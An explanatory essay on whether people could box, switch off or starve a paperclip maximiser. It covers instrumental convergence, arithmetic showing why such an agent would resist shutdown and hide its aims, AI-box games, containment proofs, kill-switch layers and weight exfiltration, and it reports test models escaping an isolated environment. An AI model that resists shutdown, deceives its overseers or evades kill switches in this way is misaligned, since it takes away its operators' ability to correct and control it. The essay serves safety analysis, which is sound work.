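# Can humans survive a paperclip maximiser? Plans to contain, shut down or starve it, and why they might fail

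## What is a paperclip maximiser, and why would it resist being stopped?

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and computer scientists use it to represent any capable system that pursues an unlimited goal and gives no weight to human welfare. The example would work equally well with postage stamps or digits of pi.

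Most people who hear about a paperclip maximiser ask why its makers couldn't just stop it. Proposals include sealing it inside an isolated computer, switching it off, designing it from the start to accept shutdown, cutting off its chips and electricity, and attacking it after it has spread. Each plan faces an opponent whose actions can be predicted from a few assumptions.

### The thought experiment

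In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used the example of a paperclip maximiser to argue that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to want what people want, such as freedom. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, from science to social skill. Such a mind might be content to serve humanity, or its only goal might be to make paperclips, in which case it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. The paper later describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine by accident. They make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

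The 2003 paper contains little more than that about paperclips, but Bostrom returned to the example over the next decade and made its assumptions clearer. The machine has one fixed goal, which no number of paperclips can fully satisfy. It is extremely capable and indifferent to people.

A brilliant machine could keep a stupid goal, because understanding what its makers meant would not give it a reason to care. Many readers doubt this. Andrew Leonard, who interviewed Bostrom in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), found the scenario "kind of dumb", since a mind that clever ought to understand its makers' intentions. Presumably it would, but *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, replies with the example of an AI built to make people smile. The AI knows that its programmers had happiness in mind, but its goal is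 still to make people smile.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind could have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it is. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a mind can be superb at working out how to get paperclips without considering whether they are worth having. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build this one, although Bostrom thought it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal than a humanlike set of values.

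Setting a finite target may not be enough to make the machine stop. Suppose the programmers ask for exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. Each further check slightly raises the probability that it succeeded, so an agent that maximises its expected success keeps checking and keeps gathering resources to check with. Bostrom noted that this holds only if the extra checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. A mild preference for leaving the world alone might be enough to make a 32-clip machine stop, but the maximiser is defined as having no such preference.

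### Goals that serve other goals

The argument that a paperclip maximiser would resist shutdown doesn't assume that it fears death or values its own existence. It depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a commuter wants a train ticket.

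In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own standard, and it would try to prevent the shutdown. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and take resources that lead to more chess, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro remarked that a nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning, while very smart people went on disputing it.

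Bostrom's 2012 paper developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns without feeling any drive to do so, because failing to file brings trouble that interferes with their other goals. Similarly, a maximiser would try to stay switched on because being switched off would interfere with making paperclips.

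The paper discusses five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. The second goal gives the maximiser the same sort of reason to resist reprogramming as to resist shutdown. If its programmers changed its goal to staples, the world would contain fewer paperclips. Bostrom considered keeping one's final goals in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can duplicate itself, and losing one copy may matter little as long as something with the same goal carries on, so a maximiser might let its operators delete a copy without resisting.

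### What a 1% chance is worth

Some arithmetic shows how little hope of success the maximiser would need. Suppose its operators are about to switch it off. If it complies, it leaves behind 1,000 paperclips. If it kept running, it would make 1,000,000. Resistance has a 1% chance of working, and to make failure as costly as possible, suppose that after a failed attempt the operators melt down every clip. The expected totals are:

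- comply: 1,000 clips
- resist: (0.01 × 1,000,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10,000 clips

Resisting produces ten times as many paperclips on average as complying, even though it fails 99 times in 100. If the operators spare the existing clips after a failed attempt, the average rises to 10,990. If they destroy them, resisting breaks even at a success rate of 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Because the machine's goal has no limit, the break-even chance shrinks as the number of paperclips it could make by resisting grows. If it could turn a planet into paperclips, even a very small chance of success would be enough to favour resisting.

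Punishment, disgrace and harm to the operators can deter people, but they affect this calculation only if they change the number of clips. The maximiser may also do better by waiting. If a month's wait would raise its chance of success from 1% to 50%, the expected total would rise to 500,000 clips, so a maximiser that could plan ahead would have reason to behave well and hide its intentions until resistance had a better chance of success.

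The result depends on the machine valuing every clip equally. In the harsher version, an agent that valued a pile of clips by the square root of its size would score compliance at about 32 and resistance at 10, so it would let its operators switch it off. *Superintelligence 12* mentions risk-averse preferences of roughly this sort as one direction for designing AI that does not expand without limit, but the thought experiment excludes them.

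### Threats and raw materials

In the Salon interview, Bostrom gave two separate reasons the machine might get rid of people: they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. A footnote in the 2012 paper includes the same two reasons: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

People threaten a paperclip maximiser only while they can interfere with it. If humanity credibly promised never to touch the off switch, or lost the ability to reach it, that reason for conflict would disappear. Competition for matter and energy would remain. Human bodies would be a small part of it, since people also occupy land, burn fuel and use metal that could go into paperclips or the factories that make them. Conflict over shutdown would probably come first, because a machine that cannot yet turn farmland into factories has little use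 for the land but already has a reason to disable the switch. A plan that settled the shutdown conflict could leave the conflict over resources untouched.

Some writers have hoped that a powerful AI would simply ignore people, because the universe holds plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examined that hope with a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state, and give the agent a utility function that adds up the value it places on each one:

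U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in the total stays the same whatever happens there. It can still gather resources there to use elsewhere, and extra resources never reduce what it is able to do. Some ways of gathering resources return at least as much as they use, as solar panels do when they generate the energy that went into making them. Taking resources in this way never lowers the agent's total, and it raises the total whenever the best plan for the other regions needs them. So an agent's indifference to the region where people live doesn't protect them. In the model, the agent trades and cooperates only as long as that brings in more than taking things by force.

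Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. Their model contains a single agent that always finds the best available strategy, and nobody fights back. It therefore shows what a maximiser would have reason to do, but not whether it would succeed. Bostrom similarly noted that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily or faces rivals of similar power.

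### Would anyone build an agent with one goal?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that power or survival would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that agents will pursue them. Thorstad argues that the step from the first to the second needs an argument. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

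Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the point to shutdown. The standard argument is that an agent is more likely to achieve a given goal if it survives, so agents with that goal will probably avoid shutdown. But real agents may have several final goals. If one of them is respect for human preferences, then staying on after an order to stop helps one goal and damages another, and what the agent does depends on how it weighs them. Defenders of the argument would have to add that the agent places no final value on human welfare and preferences, or that its other goals can often outweigh the prospect of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad regards these as strong premises that nobody has adequately supported.

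This objection doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser as Bostrom described it, because his thought experiment already includes the missing premises. The machine's only goal is to make paperclips, so it has no reason to reject a step that helps it make more, even if that step harms people. The objection does bear on whether such a machine would ever exist.

Thorstad has a reasonable case on that question. A crude, all-consuming goal is an obvious danger if programmers must write goals into a machine as simple instructions, but today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human text and pick up a good deal of moral understanding from it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research.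 The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a machine with dangerous goals would have strong reason to give the same answer. Experiments that give models the chance to act are more informative.

Events so far fit Thorstad's view better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a general-purpose AI model proved the hypothesis, and no such catastrophe followed. A system can evidently help with a task that hard without treating it as the only thing that matters.

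Having several goals still doesn't guarantee safety. Thorstad describes a possibility called rapid swamping, in which an agent cares about people but could achieve enough of something else to outweigh them. An agent that valued humanity's survival at a trillion paperclips would behave decently until it saw a way to make two trillion by sacrificing humanity. After that, it would be hard to tell from a maximiser. Thorstad responds that no one has shown that real systems will go wrong to anything like that degree. Many of the known cases of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests but hoarded keys instead.

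Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligent maximiser could well be such an agent. So the paperclip maximiser is a poor forecast of what AI companies will build, but it remains a useful test of a safety plan, because the machine has no good values to make up for the plan's defects.

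### Four stages

An AI with a reason to resist shutdown may still be unable to do so. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the case for AI as an extinction risk as a series of steps, and resistance to shutdown is only one of them. The conclusion that people could not regain control depends on the AI being far more capable than they are. It also matters where the AI is running, who can reach the hardware, and what it still needs from people. Four stages cover the main possibilities.

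1. *Confined to one system.* The AI runs on an isolated computer or cluster with few or no channels to the outside. Bostrom's 2003 paper already considered a "fettered superintelligence" of this sort, able to interact with the world only through text.
2. *Running on known servers.* The AI is connected to the world and does work there, but every copy sits in a data centre whose owners know about it and can cut the power. The large AI companies run their closed models like this today.
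3. *Copied to unknown machines.* Copies run on hardware that the authorities cannot list, or whose owners will not cooperate. Copying software costs almost nothing once the hardware exists, and shutting down any one machine now achieves little. When Oxford University Press (2014) asked Bostrom in an interview about pulling the plug, part of the answer was another question: "Where is the off-switch to the entire Internet?" At this stage the AI still relies on people for electricity, repairs and new chips.
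4. *Self-sufficient.* The AI can keep its power, machines and chip supply going without people. The machine in the Salon interview, which invents its own technologies and builds its own manufacturing plants, has reached this point or is close to it.

The stages do not measure intelligence. A superintelligence could be confined to one system, and a fairly stupid program can spread to unknown machines, as computer worms have done for decades. An AI also does not have to pass through the stages in order. If its developers publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, so it may reach unknown machines on its first day without having to escape.

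## Could it be kept in a box?

At the first of the four stages, the AI runs on one confined system, and its makers decide what that system connects to before they switch the AI on. Researchers call this boxing. Bostrom's 2014 book lists it among the methods of "capability control", which limit what an AI can do without changing its goals. A boxed paperclip maximiser would still want to turn the planet into paperclips, so its makers would be relying on the confinement to stop it.

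In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program on private data without letting the program leak any of the data. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), points to this "confinement problem" as a forerunner of AI boxing.

### Walls, text channels and oracles

Physical isolation is the simplest form of containment. The computer has no network connection, no radio and no machinery to control. It may sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

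A box like this usually has one opening, a text channel through which an operator types questions and reads answers. A narrower channel gives the AI less choice over what the operator reads. One yes-or-no answer allows two messages, and ten allow 1,024. A reply of 1,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and a space, allows 27¹⁰⁰⁰ messages, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who published an analysis of AI confinement in 2012, suggested permitting only yes-or-no answers, to make it harder for the AI to manipulate people. The benefit shrinks if the operator asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and assembles the answers into a blueprint, because the AI's answers then determine the whole blueprint.

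A third approach restricts the machine's job. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow role presents considerable challenges.

A maximiser used as an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, would still give whichever answers led to the most paperclips. Those might be true and helpful for years, until a false one would lead to more clips. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. That would catch independent errors, but several maximisers with the same goal could have the same reason to mislead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that even an oracle whose only goal was accuracy would have a reason to escape, because more computing power could improve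 its answers.

### Why a perfect seal is useless

Chalmers argued in 2010 that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", and Yampolskiy quotes him in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as part of a wider case against boxing. A perfectly sealed AI would be safe but useless, because an AI has to affect people in some way to be useful to them, and at the very least somebody has to look at it. Whatever that person sees has left the box and may change what they do.

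Suppose the operators ask the AI for a cancer drug. For the drug to be useful, people have to make it and take it, and by then the AI has acted on the world through them. The operators can test the drug first, but they will find only the harms they think to look for.

How bad this trade-off is depends on how well people can check the answers, and for some questions a simple program can do the checking. The operators might ask for the proof of a theorem, written in a language that a computer can verify, and send it straight to a proof checker that prints only "valid" or "invalid". If it printed "valid", they would know the theorem was true without reading anything the AI wrote. The AI could still decide whether to supply a valid proof, but it would have little other influence, provided the checker had no bugs for a hostile input to exploit. A nearly sealed box can therefore be useful, but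 most of what people want from a superintelligence, including the cancer drug, can't be checked this way.

Chalmers also worried about information getting into the box. An AI that had read human texts could learn a lot about human psychology and behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to release it, even without a conversation. Designers who took this seriously would tell the machine as little about people as they could. Today's language models already fail that condition because they are trained on human writing.

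The operators could test the machine in the box and release it only if it behaved well. But good behaviour would not prove the machine safe, because a maximiser could behave well while waiting for a better chance. Yampolskiy concluded in 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out. Chalmers was not sure, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and a box around one machine would not protect people from another. It would be better if the first unconfined system were benign.

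### An oracle without goals

Some researchers would rather change the kind of AI that goes into the box. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with estimated probabilities. Its developers would fix the training objective independently of any interaction with the real world, so that training never rewarded the system for changing anything.

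A prediction can still change what it predicts, as when a forecast that a candidate will win an election affects how people vote. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that it answer as if it did not exist, or had no effect on the rest of the world. They also suggest using a second copy of the system to withhold answers that would influence events in unacceptable ways.

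If this worked, it would remove the system's reason to escape, which containment alone cannot do. But it is still a research plan with gaps. The training objective has a single best solution, but a real system with finite computing power can only approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues devote part of their plan to stopping agency from emerging by accident. Users could also turn the system back into part of an agent. If someone kept asking which action would produce the most paperclips, carried out each answer and reported the result, the person and the machine together would behave much like a maximiser.

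### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, kept meeting people who thought a text channel was safe because the person at the other end could always say no. He offered to test this with a role-play. One player played the AI and the other played the gatekeeper, the only one who could release it. They exchanged typed messages in private for at least two hours.

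After two games Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules:

- The AI player may not use real-world bribes or threats.
- A release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses it knowingly. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

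The secrecy was deliberate. Yudkowsky expected outsiders who knew what had happened to decide that it would never have worked on them.

Yudkowsky played the AI in both of those games, in March and July 2002. The gatekeepers stood to receive $10 and $20 if they held out, and both let the AI go. Yudkowsky later reported three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the next two. Other people have since published accounts of their own games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, so the AI was released in only one of the two games. The player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* was less enthusiastic, and lost a great deal of time to the details of the scenario.

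These games do count against the claim that firm resolve is enough. Some gatekeepers were certain that no conversation could change their minds, and they were wrong. Even one such case should worry anyone relying on resolve alone.

Yudkowsky's five games can't show how often a gatekeeper would let an AI out. Even if they were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. They were not random, because Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Nobody outside the games can check why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

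The conditions also differ from those of a real box, some making escape easier and others making it harder. The gatekeeper lost only a few dollars by giving in, decided alone, and couldn't walk away or consult a friend. A laboratory could require several people to agree to a release, a variant that Yudkowsky suggested but had no time to run. But the AI player was a human with a couple of hours, and couldn't win by deceiving the gatekeeper about what they were agreeing to. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on one person's willpower for safety, but the games are poor evidence about a team with strict procedures.

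### A proof that containment is impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers what looks like a much stronger argument, a mathematical proof based on a 1930s result about predicting what programs will do.

The halting problem is to find a single method that can take any computer program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code, then loops for ever if the method predicts it will stop, and stops if the method predicts it will loop. The method would be wrong about this program, so it couldn't be right about all programs.

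Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from halting to harm:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something known to harm people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is only a calculation on an isolated machine. So the new program does harm if T halts, and does none if T runs for ever.
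4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. A report of "harmful" means that T halts, and a report of "harmless" means that it never will.
5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. To contain the machine, as they define containment, a control system would have to stop it when it was going to harm people and let it act otherwise. That would require the perfect harm-checker, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

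The proof that there is no perfect harm-checker is sound, but it leaves most of the practical question open, partly because of how it defines containment. A control system that never let the machine act would keep everyone safe, yet it would fail the definition because it would also block harmless actions. Step 3 of the proof also assumes that an isolated computer can't harm anyone, which is what defenders of boxing hope is true. The theorem is about deciding when to let the machine out, and has no bearing on whether the machine could escape.

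The other reason is that the theorem only rules out a checker that works for any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point soon after the theorem was published. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem with the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even though particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. Similarly, engineers can often prove things about a particular program, even though no checker can judge all programs. Yampolskiy, who expects boxing to fail, also acknowledged in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

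A single case can't be undecidable in Turing's sense. For one machine with one input, the correct answer is either "harmful" or "harmless". One program could always print "harmful" and another always print "harmless", and one of them must be right. The operators may not know which, and finding out may be extremely hard, but the theorem does not make it impossible.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a policy of refusing every program that nobody has proved safe. A checker could, for example, spend up to one day looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and let the program run only if it finds one. This checker always finishes, and it never approves a harmful program as long as its definition of harm and its model of the world are right. The theorem does guarantee that it will refuse some harmless programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static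 and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to make the related point that a system can be safe even though a given formal framework contains no proof of it. A checker relying on that framework would refuse the system, so the operators would lose the use of it, but nobody would come to harm.

A deadline also helps with an objection that Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the 2021 paper, raised in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He said that people watching a containment program could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. They can tell if the program has to refuse after a day.

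### Building something that can be checked

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AIs and describe how to build particular ones that avoid it. Developers would start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They would guarantee that the program halts by forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. A second program, the judge, would examine each output and replace anything it rejected with a stock reply already known to be acceptable. Every output would therefore meet the judge's criteria, regardless of how the AI worked internally.

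Melo and colleagues set out limits to this guarantee. If someone runs the system as an agent by feeding its outputs back in, approving each output no longer guarantees anything about the whole process. The main practical difficulty is defining the judge. To contain a superintelligent maximiser, the judge would have to recognise a dangerous molecule designed by a better chemist than anyone who worked on the judge.

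Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. They replied that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and open-ended tasks. CSER answered that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, but conceded that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice. CSER is right about the theorem, but the practical worry remains because nobody knows how to define "harms people" precisely enough to prove that a large AI system won't do it. Real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle, but this doesn't help much. Melo and colleagues point out that checking every state of a machine with just one million bits of memory would mean examining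 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

The 2021 paper makes a narrower claim than its title. In the earlier draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. The published abstract limits that claim to "total containment", and a new passage allows for approximate checkers whose error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. That would be excellent for most safety equipment but may not be enough for a maximiser. If a checker has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving each harmful plan and faces a million such plans, it has about a 63% chance of approving at least one. That figure assumes random errors, whereas a maximiser would search for the plans the checker gets wrong.

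Other writers still defend the stronger conclusion. Sawsan Haider argues that complete control is unattainable and that resources should go elsewhere, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A box might work without meeting that standard, since no prison has ever met it and prisons still hold most of their inmates.

### Boxes in use

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident shows that a system well short of superintelligence can escape an environment that a leading developer relied on to contain it. However, that environment consisted of virtual computers in the cloud, so the incident is evidence about software barriers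 on shared infrastructure, not about a physically isolated machine.

Physical isolation would be much harder to defeat, and a developer could combine it with short, checkable outputs. Chalmers thought that even an imperfect box might give people time to observe early systems, but that it would not hold a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's. The obstacle for a company is largely commercial. Bengio and colleagues say the leading developers are increasingly focused on agents that plan and act by themselves across almost every kind of work. An agent that books travel or repairs software has to connect to other people's computers, so developers could realistically keep a system in a strict box during testing, but not once they put it to work.

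## Could its operators simply switch it off?

No program can run without electricity, however intelligent it is. If a paperclip maximiser runs on machines its operators can reach, they can stop it by cutting the power or isolate it by disconnecting the network. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told the journalist Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." He said that doing the same on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

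People could switch off a paperclip maximiser if they noticed the danger in time and could reach every computer that mattered. Many people think the ability to turn off a computer is enough to settle the matter. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, responded to a scenario in which AI causes human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that they would then turn the computers off.

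Whether a shutdown worked would also depend on the kind of switch. A shutdown command sent over a network passes through software, and a capable AI with access to that software might block the command or fake a confirmation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the view that one of a superintelligence's first subgoals would be to disable its own kill switch. The AI couldn't hack a manual circuit breaker with no network connection, but it could still try to influence the person operating the breaker. Data centres also have backup batteries and generators, so the operators would have to disconnect those too.

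### Where the switches are

Operators usually want to stop one misbehaving program without turning off everything around it. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes switches at several levels, from the hardware up to the software that lets an AI act. Each level has both narrow and broad switches. Each also has at least one "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown but may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

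The narrowest switches are in the application, the product a customer uses. It includes the harness, a program that passes the model's instructions to tools such as a web browser and returns the results. The business running the product can usually halt it. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that stops a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Halting an application barely disturbs anyone else, but it stops only one use of the model. An agent that had stolen other credentials might keep working with those.

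A developer can evidently withdraw a leading model, in about a day, from everyone worldwide who uses it through the developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. By the next day, Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality at scale. But neither model was trying to prevent the shutdown, and a model with no customers can still run inside its developer's data centres.

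Cloud companies and internet providers control the network and can block a single address or disconnect many. An AI cut off this way keeps running but can no longer send instructions or receive information, so investigators can examine it while it runs. Anything it has already started on other people's computers continues.

A data centre's operator can cut the power to one machine or to the whole building. The operator is often a cloud company that rents computers to the AI's developer, and the same building may hold the records and websites of thousands of unrelated businesses. Cutting all the power is the surest way to stop whatever is running there, but it also does the most damage to bystanders.

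Operators can also disconnect individual chips. A large model runs across many chips at once, so losing one may interrupt that copy of the model. But cloud software commonly restarts the work on a spare machine after a hardware failure, so operators would have to turn that feature off as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that could operate at a data centre. Limiting the connections could hamper a very large model while letting smaller jobs continue. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission, which would let whoever issues the permission shut them down by withholding it.

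A targeted shutdown works only if the operators know where the agent is running. If a rogue agent is on one of 10,000 servers and nobody knows which, the operators can search while it keeps running, or cut off all 10,000 and interrupt the work on the other 9,999. Feldgoise and colleagues say that responders need to find out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking an address or restricting access may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but if an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several owners may have to coordinate broader shutdowns.

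### More than one machine

Even in normal use, a popular model runs in so many places that "there's no single plug to pull," as Axios puts it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a scenario in which an engineer discovers that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT, the separate services that let other businesses use the model, and the customised versions, across several data centres.

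This slows a shutdown but doesn't prevent it. A company that runs its own model can keep a list of every copy and practise turning them all off. The June shutdown suggests that such a list is manageable, but a copy that isn't on the list is a much bigger problem.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that such a copy might take refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or that the AI might run smaller, more efficient versions of itself on stolen computers. A maximiser survives if even one copy does. If there were 100 copies and people had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

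The best reply is that the AI has to get its first copy out before anyone acts. It must move a very large file of weights out and find machines that can run it. Operators can slow this down by limiting how much data leaves the building. If the weights filled one terabyte and only ten gigabytes could leave each day, smuggling out a complete copy would take 100 days, during which a local switch could still stop the AI.

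Once a copy of the AI has left its operators' computers, people would need something that worked everywhere. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) set aside local measures such as cutting power to data centres and examined three options with global reach. None of them looked reliable, and Vermeer concluded that preventing the situation was paramount. That is a good reason to have local switches ready before the first copy leaves.

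### Services that depend on it

An AI may be doing something that people can't safely interrupt. Conscious Entities' *the kill switch* (2016) gives the example of a computer running air traffic control. If someone switched it off, the controllers might not be able to land all the planes with pencil and paper. Druzin and colleagues extend the worry to power grids, communications and the financial system.

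The usual answer, also given by Conscious Entities, is to keep simpler backup systems and make sure people can take important tools back from the AI and run them by hand. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have officials consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The June shutdown was a mild case, because Anthropic's customers lost only its two newest models and could fall back on older ones, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) still found frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

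Backups become unreliable if nobody uses them. Controllers who never work without the AI forget how to, and a company that has paid for an AI has little desire to keep paying for the system it replaced. Backups therefore work only for organisations that regularly turn the AI off and check that they can manage without it.

Some of those who depend on the AI would not manage without it, and people might die. But if a shutdown would kill 10,000 people and leaving the AI on might kill all eight billion, shutting it down saves more lives on average as long as the chance of extinction is above one in 800,000. The switch would still work, but dependence on the AI would make a false alarm more harmful. Nobody would know the real probability, and whoever had to decide would be weighing foreseeable deaths against a catastrophe they might not believe in.

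A maximiser would have reason to make shutting it down more disruptive. It could make itself useful in as many hospitals and power stations as possible, which would look like commercial success to outsiders. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence might arrange for something harmful to happen if anyone tried to shut it down, or convince people that it had done so.

### The treacherous turn

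The operators also have to know that there is something to switch off. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a story from Bostrom's 2014 book about how they might not realise this. Over many years, people notice that AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter. Driverless cars crash less as they improve, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. A group of researchers then tests a promising general AI in isolation and finds that it, too, behaves better as its intelligence grows, so they let it out.

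The trend was real, but it reverses once the AI is strong enough to get its way. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak and then, "without warning or provocation", begins to reshape the world according to its own goal. *Treacherous Turn* describes the change as a threshold in capability. The operators can shut the agent down until it crosses that threshold and can resist them, so before then it may want to appear friendly.

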